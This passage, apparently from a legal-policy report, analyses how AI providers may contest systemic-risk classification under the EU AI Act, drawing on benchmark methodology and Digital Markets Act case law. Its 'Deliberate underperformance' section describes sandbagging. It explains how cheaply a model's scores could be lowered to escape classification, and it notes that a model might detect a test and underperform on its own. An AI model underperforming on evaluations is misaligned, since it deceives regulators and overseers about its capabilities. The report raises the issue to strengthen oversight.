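The effect can be very large even without bad intent. In the experts' annex, DeepSeek R1 ranks 31st of 33 models, with 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, while Vals AI measured 83.2% on the same benchmark. The experts explain that the model kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Their screen would have excluded it at the first step. Its 7.1% on GPQA-diamond should have been a warning, since random guessing among four options gives about 25%.

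The same problem may still affect current scores. Vals AI lists Mistral Medium 3.5 at 34.9% on GPQA-diamond, below the much older and smaller Mistral Small 3.1 at 44.2%, even though Medium 3.5 scores a respectable 75.3% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA-diamond test run was most likely faulty, and a provider that cited such a score in a notification would be citing an error.

Scores on agent tests vary at least as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI used its own harness, the software through which a model takes the test. With a neutral harness, the same model scored 62.7%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Two equally good models could therefore score 37 points apart if one were tested with a neutral harness and the other with a tailored one.

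Simple question-and-answer tests are also affected, but less so. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, attributing the difference to settings. The experts' annex lists 56%. In the formula, a ten-point difference on this test changes the result by 0.33, nearly the gap between Qwen 3.8 27B and Claude Fable 5.1. Such large differences are probably unusual. In a later comparison by Epoch AI, the developers' figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large were all within three points of its results.

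The reference model's score also depends on who measures it. The annex lists GPT-4o at 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, while Vals AI measured between 50% and 54%, depending on the version. With the higher figure, the cut-off would be about 1.3 instead of 0.99. A provider should therefore test its own model and the comparison models itself, using the same prompts and software, instead of taking the leading models' scores from their announcements.

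Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to prescribe the procedure for the question-and-answer tests. The model would reason step by step and see no worked examples, and for three of the four tests the score would be the average of three runs. They believe this leaves little room for weak elicitation, but their procedure does not specify how long a model may reason, which is what went wrong with DeepSeek R1. For agent tests they would require only a few standard tools, because they think the regulator needs to compare models, not to find each one's maximum performance.

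### Deliberate underperformance

A provider could also make the model itself do worse on the tests, which is called sandbagging. It could train the model to fail certain questions, or weaken it on whichever test would lower the overall score most.

The three-step screen makes it easier to avoid classification by lowering a model's scores than the experts acknowledge. A provider would have to take about 20 points off Model B's GPQA-diamond result to bring it below the cut-off through the formula. Losing a little over seven points on MMLU-Pro would be enough to get it out at the first step, and nobody would then run the other tests. If the regulator used a screen at all, it would do better to give every contesting model the full set of tests. Cost is a weak reason to stop early when a company has spent tens of millions of euros on training.

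The experts propose barring providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose providers that do. The experts also propose that the regulator could keep hidden test sets. If the regulator uses the provider's stated methods and gets substantially better results than the provider did, the regulator's results should count. They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers see low scores as a sign of a poor product.

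Reputation is the least convincing of these. A notification is confidential, so a provider can send low scores to the AI Office and advertise high ones. Doing so openly would be careless, though, because the advertisement would be evidence against the provider. The proposal also does not cover a model that detects a test and underperforms without instruction from its developer.

The Commission can now use its enforcement powers to check a provider's scores. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that access alone is not enough, because test results also depend on decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. The same problem arises when a provider contests a classification, so a provider that stopped improving its prompts after two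 days should say so and explain why it expected no further gain.

None of these powers helps much with a forecast, because the Commission cannot test a model that does not exist yet, although it can ask for the trial models and the logs.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data, so that its score partly reflects memorisation rather than ability. Public benchmarks are the most exposed. The experts want public tests so that providers can assess themselves, but they also suggest private tests to limit contamination, and these two aims conflict.

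Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, usually makes the model look more capable than it is. This hurts a provider contesting classification, which may want to add results from private tests to show that its public scores are inflated. But if the leading models are the contaminated ones, their inflated scores make the provider's model look further behind, which helps its case. The Commission should therefore be wary of a comparison in which the provider removed test questions from its own training data but knows nothing about the training data of the other models.

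Companies that rank models have moved towards private tests. Artificial Analysis doubled the share of private tests in its index to 40% in September 2026, to make the index harder to game. A provider that has a choice should prefer results from private tests, since neither it nor its competitors could have trained on the questions.

### The proposal to add safety benchmarks

In a companion study, Vanschoren proposes that classification should also depend on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output or helps with harmful tasks. Vanschoren calls this a dual trigger. The proposal has two tiers:

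- All general-purpose models take inexpensive capability tests, along with short tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that stays below the capability threshold and raises no red flags normally needs no further safety testing.
- Models above the threshold, and models meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, take targeted tests on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

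The Commission has not adopted this proposal either. The proposal would make contesting harder for some providers, because a model could trail the leaders on every general test and still be classified as a systemic risk for its results on a safety test. The effect on a frontier model with excellent safety results is less clear. The study describes classifying models on a "combination" of general and safety results, and such a model could escape classification if it had to meet both criteria. That would conflict with the Commission's refusal to consider mitigations, since a model may pass a safety test only because its provider trained it to refuse.

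Under the current rules, a provider should be careful about using safety results as evidence that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. A good result on AILuminate, for example, shows that the model refuses dangerous requests, but the provider has to prove that the model could not fulfil them. To do that, the provider would have to test a version without refusal training.

The tests are also uneven. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests quite mature but finds common standards lacking overall. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. This is a serious problem for a provider arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because that argument depends on comparing the model with others.

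A contesting provider could already use one measure on Vanschoren's list, the time horizon estimated by the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete on its own half the time. Vanschoren lists it under loss of control, but it measures capability and, unlike a percentage score, has no fixed maximum. For example, stating that the provider's model manages 20-minute tasks while the leading models manage tasks that take a day or more is much clearer than citing a six-point difference on a saturated test.

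### A model evidence file

The consortium from the previous section, which plans a model for Maltese, Irish and similar languages, is a good candidate for the capability argument. Suppose it will train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.4×10^25 FLOP including post-training, and must notify before training starts. Its file might contain the following evidence (the figures for the consortium's own model are invented).

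| Document | Content | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of capabilities | Forecast of 74–80% on MMLU-Pro and 58–68% on GPQA-diamond, against more than 92% for the leaders on both | Both tests are close to saturation |
| Results on harder tests | Forecasts for coding agents, long tasks and a private test set | Small trial models score near zero, so there is little to extrapolate from |
| Scaling analysis | Five trial models with 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP, and the error when the first four predict the fifth | The final model needs 140 times more compute than the largest trial |
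| Training plan | No reinforcement learning for reasoning or tool use | The consortium could change the plan |
| Data description | Shares of each language, of code and of repeated text | Code and science may still make up trillions of tokens |
| Test record | Prompts, token limits, software, number of runs, all results including the best | The consortium chose the settings |
| Outside check | An independent evaluator repeats the tests on the largest trial model | The evaluator cannot test the final one |
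| Note on manipulation | Persuasion tests in Maltese and Irish | Tests of this kind are immature, and few exist in these languages |

The forecast of 58–68% on GPQA-diamond will probably draw the most questions. Qwen 3.8 27B scores 88.9% with about a quarter of the parameters, so the AI Office could reasonably doubt that a competent team would do so much worse with a larger model. The consortium has to answer with its training plan and data. It could point out that Grok 4 Fast gained 23 points on this test from reasoning, which the consortium's model will not have. But this also makes the forecast fragile, because a similar gain from reasoning would raise the consortium's model to 81–91%, close to the leaders.

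The consortium could strengthen the scaling analysis by training one more trial model with 10^24 FLOP. The final model would then need only 14 times as much compute as the largest trial, but the extra run would use about 7% of the planned compute. This is probably not worthwhile for a provider that expects to trail by a wide margin, but it may be the best evidence available to one that expects to be close.

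The outside check is voluntary, and the AI Office is still working out how independent evaluation should work. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the European Commission invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, who are independent of the provider but have employee-like access to its models, staff and documents. The workshop concerns models already in the systemic-risk class, but an evaluator with that access could also confirm that a provider contesting its classification had made a real effort to get good results, which can't be established from scores alone.

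The file should include the range for every forecast, and the argument should hold at the top of each range. The consortium should also give the date when it will have actual results and promise to send them, whatever they are.

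## How the Commission judges the arguments

The provider bears the burden of proof, so its model stays in the systemic-risk class if the evidence is inconclusive. It is less clear how strong the evidence has to be, because the Guidelines describe the standard with the word "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52. The word comes from an EU law on large online platforms, and the EU courts have already interpreted it in that context.

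### Who has to prove what

Once the compute figure is established, the provider must prove everything else. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. Under Article 52(3), the Commission "shall reject" the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" this.

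Read literally, the "and" obliges the Commission to reject arguments only if they are both poorly substantiated and unpersuasive. It leaves open what happens to a well-documented case that still does not persuade. The legislators were probably describing one failure in two ways. A provider would gain little from the gap anyway, since the presumption would still apply to its model.

The European Commission's Guidelines place "the burden of adducing evidence" on the provider, which already follows from Article 52. For the capability argument, the Commission will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Guidelines set no such test for the no-risk argument, so a provider that concedes high-impact capabilities has to meet the wording of Article 52 itself.

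When the Commission uses the Annex XIII criteria to designate a model below the compute threshold, it cannot rely on the presumption that applies above it and must itself show that the model should be classified as posing systemic risk.

### The Digital Markets Act as the source

The Digital Markets Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched position. As the General Court (2024) explained in *ByteDance v Commission*, the Act presumes that a company meets these criteria if it reaches certain thresholds. The company must have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offer the service in at least three member states. The service must also have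 at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

Article 3(5) lets a company rebut these presumptions, in words very close to those of the AI Act.

| Point | Digital Markets Act, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| When to argue | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
| What to submit | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" | The same words |
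| How often it should succeed | "exceptionally" | "exceptionally" |
| What the company concedes | It "meets all the thresholds" | The model "meets that requirement" |
| Where the reason must lie | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
| What the company must show | It does not meet the requirements for a gatekeeper | The model does not present systemic risks |
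| Weak arguments | The Commission "may" reject them if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | The Commission "shall" reject them |
| Strong arguments | The Commission "may" open a market investigation | No further step |

A market investigation is a longer inquiry in which the Commission also questions the company's rivals and customers.

The Guidelines' sentence on the burden of proof repeats recital 23 of the Digital Markets Act almost word for word. It refers to "quantitative thresholds" in the plural, although Article 51(2) of the AI Act contains only one. Recital 23 also lists the amount by which user numbers exceed the thresholds as a factor for the Commission to consider, which is very likely the source of the Guidelines' idea of weighing excess compute. Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the systemic-risk class,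 but nothing in Article 52 requires it to publish its decisions on contested classifications. For now, the platform cases are the best available guide to how the Commission will reason.

### How strong the evidence has to be

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, told the General Court that a company should only have to raise doubts or offer prima facie evidence (evidence that would be enough if nobody answered it). The court disagreed. It concluded from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard is high, and that a company's case against the presumptions needs a "high degree of plausibility". But it also held that the Commission may not insist on evidence that rebuts a presumption "once and for all".

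ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, whose advice does not bind the Court, proposed that it dismiss the appeal. The Court has not yet ruled. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi kept the standard but restated it as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for "high degree of plausibility" and found the phrase only in the ByteDance case, so there is little older case law showing what it means in practice.

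The Advocate General's version is more usable for an AI provider. A weakness is easy to identify in a benchmark forecast whose upper end overlaps with the leading models' scores, or in test results reported without the prompts and token limits used.

The Commission has a reasonable case for reading "manifestly" into the AI Act. Under the Digital Markets Act, arguments are not sufficiently substantiated "because they do not manifestly call into question" the presumptions, so "manifestly" is part of what "sufficiently substantiated" means there. Two years later, legislators reused "sufficiently substantiated" in nearly the same sentence of the AI Act, presumably knowing what it meant, and they also kept "exceptionally".

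But they left out "manifestly". In a later case about Microsoft's browser Edge, the General Court treated a difference between the 2020 proposal for the Digital Markets Act and the final text as deliberate, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026). A provider could argue that the omission of "manifestly" was deliberate too.

In the Digital Markets Act, the word "manifestly" is part of the test for who gets a market investigation. The final question, after the investigation, is closer to the one in Article 52. In the Edge case, it was whether Microsoft had put forward sufficiently substantiated arguments "to demonstrate" that Edge was not an important gateway, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026). Schrepel reports that Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" in setting the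 standard "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi, the high standard rests mostly on "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52.

On the text alone, the provider has the better argument, but winning it might not help. Without the Guidelines' test, the provider has to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks, which is arguably harder than calling a presumption into question. At the May 2026 appeal hearing, described in Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, ByteDance itself argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests, a strict one for escaping designation and an easier one for obtaining an investigation. The Commission replied that there is only one test. Yet in some of its own platform decisions it had distinguished arguments that manifestly call the presumptions into question from arguments that "clearly and comprehensively" show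 that a company is not a gatekeeper, and only the second kind succeeded without an investigation.

The Guidelines set the easier of those two tests, so a contesting provider should accept it and cite *ByteDance* to show that it requires high plausibility, not certainty. The provider should object only if the Commission uses "manifestly" as a reason not to examine the evidence properly.

### What worked for platforms and what failed

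In September 2023 the Commission accepted outright the arguments against applying the gatekeeper presumptions to Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser. It rejected ByteDance's arguments without an investigation. It investigated Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Edge, Bing and advertising service, and in February 2024 decided not to designate any of them.

Edge is the most instructive success because Opera, a rival browser company, challenged the decision and the General Court examined the evidence closely. Edge had more than enough users to meet the thresholds, but it accounted for only 5.8% of web page views in Europe in December 2022, against 59% for Chrome and 22% for Safari, according to PPC Land. The court held that the Commission could rely on this comparison, and that the Digital Markets Act does not give the absolute number of users more weight than other considerations.

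A provider with a weak model and a large compute total is in much the same position as Microsoft was. It meets an absolute compute threshold but argues that its model is weak compared with the leading models. Its legal argument is stronger than Microsoft's, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, whereas the judges had to infer that a comparison was relevant to being an "important gateway".

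Opera also pointed to the advantages Microsoft gave Edge by installing it on every Windows computer, pinning it to the taskbar and showing users a discouraging message when they tried to download a rival. The court accepted all of this but found that it had achieved little, since even on Windows computers Edge had 20% to 30% of browsing time and Chrome had 50% to 60%. Compute, a good dataset and an experienced team are similar advantages. They are reasons to expect a capable model, and a provider can answer them by showing that the model did not turn out to be capable.

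Opera's argument that Edge should be judged only on personal computers also failed, because the Digital Markets Act defines the service as web browsers, without distinguishing between devices. This partly supports the overall comparison that the consortium with the Maltese-language model needs, but it does not settle the point.

ByteDance relied on several true statements about TikTok that failed as evidence. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* lists them: TikTok had no ecosystem of connected services, its users also used other networks, it was small compared with its rivals, and its advertisers were not very engaged. ByteDance also argued that its market value came mainly from China.

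- **Value from China.** The General Court held that the origin of the value was irrelevant in itself, because a company can spend money earned in China on its position in Europe. ByteDance might have shown that something prevented it from doing so, but it offered no such evidence.
- **Low EU turnover.** The Commission had called this irrelevant, and the court found that to be an error. Low turnover can support a rebuttal together with other arguments. By itself it could not succeed, since ByteDance had met the alternative threshold of market value.
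- **Users of several networks.** The court noted that this is common, and unsurprising for TikTok, whose users were already on Facebook and Instagram when it arrived. The Commission had also found that people spent far more time on TikTok than on its rivals.

All of these facts could be true of a real gatekeeper. An AI provider makes the same mistake if it argues that its customers also use other models, that it earns little in Europe or that it is a young company catching up, because the provider of a leading model could say the same. Poor results on hard tests, despite good elicitation, are much stronger evidence that a model is not among the leaders.

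ByteDance did persuade the court that the Commission may not discard an argument merely because it contains no figures, as long as the argument relates directly to the presumption. The court observed that nobody could ever rebut the presumption if companies could rely only on the figures behind the threshold. By the same reasoning, the Commission cannot reject a model's test results merely because the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Recital 23 of the Digital Markets Act does exclude claims about efficiencies, meaning the benefits of what the company does. The AI Act has no matching exclusion, but a model's benefits would be just as irrelevant to its classification.

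A provider should also not rely on an earlier decision about another provider's model. The General Court held that the Commission must assess each case individually and that its decisions on other companies do not bind it. An earlier acceptance would in any case become outdated quickly with AI models.

### Where the comparison with platforms breaks down

The Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days to decide on a notification. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and received a decision on 5 September. If the Commission opens a market investigation after a rebuttal, it should aim to finish within five months, and its investigation of iMessage lasted from 5 September 2023 to 12 February 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Joined Cases T-1079/23, T-1080/23* (2026).

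Neither Article 52 of the AI Act nor the Guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's decision. A provider can invoke Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles people to a decision within a reasonable time, but this does little to secure a decision by a particular date. Delay also hurts an AI provider more than it hurt Apple, because the provider has the full systemic-risk duties while it waits. Apple had no gatekeeper duties for iMessage while the Commission investigated.

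The lack of an intermediate investigation is probably the more serious difference. Wolters Kluwer points out that every service that reached a market investigation after a rebuttal escaped designation. In these cases the evidence was too strong to dismiss but not strong enough to accept at once. Biondi even argues that the Commission must investigate such cases, reading "may open" in Article 3(5) as an obligation. Under the AI Act the Commission can only accept or reject the provider's arguments, and a borderline case could easily end in rejection because the provider has the burden of proof.

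The provider has a partial answer in the Charter's principle of good administration. In the Edge case the General Court held that this principle requires the Commission to investigate diligently and impartially. The Commission must consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably have obtained, but it need not search for everything that might bear on a case. It met that duty for Edge by questioning competitors and business users and checking one source of usage data against others. The court was discussing market investigations, but the Charter applies to all the Commission's decisions. If the Commission distrusts good test results that a provider submits for a finished model, it should arguably repeat the tests before rejecting the provider's arguments. If the model is unfinished and the provider submits only a forecast, the Commission has much less to check.

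The presumption based on training compute is also weaker than the one based on user numbers. A service with 45 million users in the EU is almost automatically important to businesses that want to reach them. Training compute is an input that a developer can waste, so it is a less reliable sign of capability, and a provider could reasonably ask the Commission to accept less evidence against the presumption. The link between compute and capability also weakens over time. In 2030, 45 million users will still be roughly the same share of the EU's population, but a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be further behind the leaders if they keep improving.

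The Commission has good reason to be more cautious about a provider's test results than about the usage figures for Microsoft's Edge browser. Outside companies measured how many people used Edge, and Microsoft had no practical way to make it look unpopular for three years. A provider contesting its classification runs its own tests and benefits from low scores, so the Commission would be right to discount a narrow gap that depends on the test settings. It would be sensible to require the same degree of plausibility as in *ByteDance*, and to expect a wide gap or independently repeated tests before finding that the provider has met that standard.

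### How far compute exceeds the threshold

The Guidelines identify the following elements for the Commission to assess:

- how far the model's training compute indicates that it is among the most advanced models at the time of notification
- how far that compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP
- anything else that affects the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark scores.

They assign no weights, but the amount of excess compute can still easily decide a case, as two invented models show. Both are trained on the cluster from the borderline example, with 8,192 H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

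| | Model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP | Model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the threshold | 1.1 | 20 |
| Range within the 30% margin | 7.7×10^24 to 1.43×10^25 | 1.4×10^26 to 2.6×10^26 |
| Time on the cluster | 39 days | Almost two years |
| Likeliest explanation of poor scores | A fairly ordinary model | A failed training run or a faulty test |

Suppose that 30% of models just above the threshold are among the most advanced, as are 95% of models at twenty times the threshold. Two providers, one with a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP and the other with a model at 2×10^26, each submit results that a model trailing the leaders would be ten times as likely to produce as one of the leaders. The odds that the first model trails rise from 7:3 to 70:3, a probability of about 96%. The odds for the second rise from 5:95 to 50:95, a probability of about 34%, so it is still more likely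 than not to be one of the leaders. To reach 96%, its provider would need results that a trailing model would be about 440 times as likely to produce.

The percentages are made up, and the Commission does not calculate like this, but the reasoning is sound. Evidence that is good enough for one provider can be far too weak for another. The provider at 1.1×10^25 FLOP needs a careful comparison with the leading models. The provider at 2×10^26 FLOP also has to explain why its model is mediocre after it spent perhaps hundreds of millions of euros on it. Instead of a forecast, it needs training logs and results from the finished model to support that explanation.

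Weighing how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold is a little unfair to a provider whose only argument is that it wasted the excess, because the more it wasted, the more it has to prove. The provider can reduce this problem by breaking down its total compute by use. For example, compute used to generate synthetic data that was later discarded counts in full towards the threshold but may have added almost nothing to the model.

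The platform cases do not establish how far above the compute threshold a model must be to count as far above it. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, nearly three times the user threshold, and the Commission regarded that as far above it. But user numbers cannot exceed the population, while compute can vary by a factor of a hundred between models. Relative to that range, a model at 2.8×10^25 FLOP, also nearly three times the threshold, is not far above it.

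A provider just over the threshold may benefit from arguing that its model's compute is not "indicative". If the leading models took ten times as much compute, 1.1×10^25 FLOP is poor evidence that a model is one of them. This is hard to prove because leading developers seldom publish their compute figures, though the AI Office will know many of these figures because every notification has to state the compute.

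### The provider's rights before the decision

Article 41 of the Charter gives the provider the right to answer a draft rejection and to see its file, except where access would breach other people's confidentiality or business secrets. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the provider's arguments.

An AI provider that expects a large training run can approach the AI Office well before the two-week notification period. ByteDance met the Commission four times before it notified. Its notification is also a useful example of arguing in the alternative. The company claimed that TikTok was a different kind of service, then that it did not meet one of the thresholds, and finally that the presumptions were wrong in any event. An AI provider could likewise argue that its model is not general-purpose, that the model's compute is below the threshold and, if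 both points fail, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

The Guidelines do not specify how long the provider has to answer a draft decision. The Commission sent ByteDance its preliminary views on 26 July 2023 and received the reply on 2 August. The Commission was working to a 45-day limit in that case. The AI Act has no such limit, so a provider that needs to run new tests has good reason to ask for more time. It could cite the 21-day minimum that the Commission allows in proceedings about fines.

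The draft should contain the facts the Commission relies on, though an omission does not always invalidate the decision. ByteDance complained that the final decision treated it as having an ecosystem, a view the Commission had never put to it. The General Court agreed that the Commission had not raised this view with ByteDance, but upheld the decision because the remaining grounds were enough. A provider should therefore answer every ground in a draft, including those that look minor.

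Submitting new evidence at this stage is riskier than Article 52 suggests. The General Court held only that a company cannot withhold its rebuttal evidence and produce it for the first time in court. According to Schrepel, Biondi goes further and considers that the Digital Markets Act requires a company to submit all such evidence with its notification. If the Court of Justice follows him and later applies the same rule to AI models, the Commission could disregard test results submitted after a notification based on forecasts. The rule would suit AI models poorly, because a platform reports users it already has, while an AI provider often has only forecasts. This risk is another reason for the provider to describe its planned tests and expected scores in the notification, so that later results confirm an argument it has already made.

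Access to the file matters most when the Commission relies on information about other companies' models. Unpublished scores and compute figures from a competitor's notification are likely to be business secrets. EU authorities and courts often disclose ranges instead of exact figures in such cases. The published ByteDance judgment, for example, gives some of the company's figures only as more than 45 million or less than €7.5 billion. A provider should ask for ranges narrow enough to show whether its own model falls inside or outside the leading group.

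The General Court enforces the Commission's duty to give reasons. In June 2026 it annulled the designation of Meta's Marketplace because the Commission had not adequately explained it, but upheld that of Messenger, RTÉ reported. The reasons can be short, though. In the Edge case, the court accepted a brief passage on Microsoft's dependence on Blink, the software Edge uses to display web pages, partly because Opera also builds on Blink and knew what that dependence involved. An AI provider will understand most technical reasons just as easily. A rejection should still identify the models the Commission used for comparison and explain why the provider's results did not show a sufficient gap. Otherwise the provider cannot tell which part of its evidence failed.

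## The effects of the decision and when contesting is worthwhile

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a provider whose challenge is rejected has had the systemic-risk duties since its model met the condition for classification. If the challenge is accepted, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. Contesting therefore does not postpone the duties, but it can end them early.

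### One contest from notification to deadline

In this example, the provider of the model from the notification section, whose planned training run needs 1.03×10^25 FLOP, contests the classification. The Commission's dates below are invented because the Act sets no deadline for its decision.

| Date | What happens | Article 55 duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The provider notifies, presents its arguments and starts pre-training | Not yet |
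| 19 April | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | Begin |
| 31 May | The Commission sends a draft rejection | Continue |
| 28 June | The provider answers with results from the finished model | Continue |
| 26 July | The Commission decides | Continue after a rejection, end after an acceptance |
| 6 October | Last day to challenge a rejection in court | Continue, even if the provider sues |

If the provider did nothing about the duties while it waited, a rejection on 26 July would leave it 14 weeks in breach.

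It is less clear what happens if the provider did nothing to comply and then won. Under the wording of the Guidelines, it still broke the rules for 14 weeks, because the model is "no longer" in the class only once the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. The provider could reasonably reply that Article 51(1)(a) covers models that have high-impact capabilities, and that the Commission has just accepted that this one lacks them. A fine seems unlikely, but the provider cannot know in April that it will win.

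If the Commission accepted the forecasts before 19 April, the duties would never begin. But it would have seven weeks to decide, which is short for a model that nobody can test yet.

An acceptance requires the provider to notify again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, if it learns of such a change in advance, or if it discovers that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Suppose the provider had argued that it would not use reinforcement learning for reasoning, but its management approves such training in November 2027. The provider should notify when management approves the training, without waiting for it to end. The Guidelines set no period for this second notification, so the two weeks of Article 52(1) are a sensible limit.

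The Commission may then replace its acceptance with a rejection, in which case the model "becomes" a model with systemic risk. That word suggests the duties start with the new decision or with the change itself, which is fair to a provider that was honest in March and later changed its plans. If the provider misled the Commission, the duties could well apply from 19 April, because EU law allows an institution to retroactively withdraw a favourable decision that the beneficiary obtained with false information.

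If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments against classification, later progress by other companies does not endanger that decision, since it only widens the gap between the model and the most advanced ones. The decision might be at risk if the model becomes popular, because the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII.

### Going to court

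A provider can ask the General Court to annul a rejection under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It has two months from the day it receives the decision, plus a fixed ten days that the court's rules add for distance. In the example, the deadline is 6 October. If the provider misses the deadline, the rejection becomes final, and the provider cannot challenge it in a later case about a fine.

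The court reviews whether the decision is lawful, not whether it would classify the model the same way. The provider can argue that the Commission misread the Act, broke a procedural rule, gave inadequate reasons or got the facts wrong. On complex technical questions, EU courts give the Commission some discretion and look for manifest errors, but they also check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. A dispute about how to weigh two benchmarks is therefore hard to win. A provider has better prospects if the Commission ignored a test result or never identified the models it used for comparison. The provider can also cite the Guidelines against the Commission, because EU courts do not let an institution depart from its own published guidelines without good reason.

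The court looks at the facts as they stood when the Commission decided. If the Commission rejected a provider's forecast and the finished model turns out as weak as the provider predicted, the provider cannot rely on those results in court and has to ask the Commission to reconsider.

Annulling a rejection also has limited effect, because the model is in the class under Article 51, not because of the Commission's decision. The Commission must consider the arguments again, and the duties continue until it makes a new decision. Annulling a designation under Annex XIII achieves more, since the model was in the class only because of the designation.

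The same problem affects interim relief. Suing does not suspend a decision, but the President of the General Court can suspend one if the applicant has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and if the balance of interests favours suspension. Suspending a rejection would change nothing for the provider, because the duties come from the Act. The provider would need an order treating its model as outside the class, which courts seldom grant. Compliance costs are also financial, and EU judges rarely regard financial harm as irreparable. ByteDance asked for suspension of TikTok's gatekeeper designation, a more natural case for suspension, but the President refused in February 2024 because the company had not shown urgency.

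A case can also take years. ByteDance got its judgment in eight months because the court used an expedited procedure, but Meta waited more than two and a half years for its ruling on Marketplace, and few AI models are still a company's main product after that long.

| Problem | Remedy | When | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission rejects the arguments | Action for annulment | Within two months and ten days | A new decision; the duties continue meanwhile |
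| The Commission designates the model | Action for annulment | Within two months and ten days | The end of the designation |
| Facts have changed since an Annex XIII designation | Request for reassessment | After six months | A new assessment |
| The Commission does not decide | Formal call to act, then an action for failure to act | Two months for the Commission to respond, then two months and ten days to sue | A ruling that it must decide |
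| The Commission imposes a fine | Action for annulment | Within two months and ten days | The court may cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The action for failure to act is the closest thing a contesting provider has to a deadline for the Commission. It can succeed only if the Commission has taken unreasonably long, so a formal call to act would probably be premature two months after the notification but would look quite reasonable after nine months of silence on a finished model.

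### Reassessment of a designation

Article 52(5) separately allows a provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII to request a reassessment, at the earliest six months after the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider may ask again after another six months. The Commission must take the request into account but may decide not to reassess the model.

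The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". A large fall in the number of business users would qualify. The release of much stronger models arguably would too, because designation depends on capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A complaint that the Commission misjudged the model from the start would not qualify, because it is not a new reason.

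A provider that believes its designation was wrong from the start has to argue this in court, and the deadline to sue passes before the provider can request a reassessment. If the Commission designates a model on 4 October 2027, the provider has until 14 December to sue but cannot request a reassessment before 4 April 2028. A provider that waits for the reassessment to make this argument will be too late to sue and unable to use the argument in the reassessment.

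### What winning saves

The savings go beyond the Article 55 work, because the Code of Practice also requires the provider to organise itself for that work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible need staff, money, information and computing power. A large company can probably find most of this in its existing teams, while a laboratory with 60 employees may have to hire. The report interprets these requirements partly in light of proportionality, which helps a small provider argue for a leaner arrangement.

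The Code also eases some requirements for less capable models. A provider may compare its model with a "safe reference model", for example one that has already been through the full risk assessment and that the provider knows well. If its model is similarly safe or safer on a given risk, the provider does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk. It may also not have to publish a summary of its safety report. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for support in following the Code.

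This relief is available for much the same models as the capability argument. It is smaller than the relief from a successful contest, but the provider can apply it without first persuading the Commission that the presumption is wrong, which makes contesting less worthwhile.

A provider that already has another model in the systemic-risk class saves even less from a successful challenge. Under the Guidelines, it may develop some mitigations once and apply them to all its models. It would still need the framework, the security team and the reporting line for its leading model, so taking a weaker model out of the class removes only that model's own evaluations and paperwork.

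A provider can put these points into a rough calculation. Contesting pays for itself when

p · S · T > K

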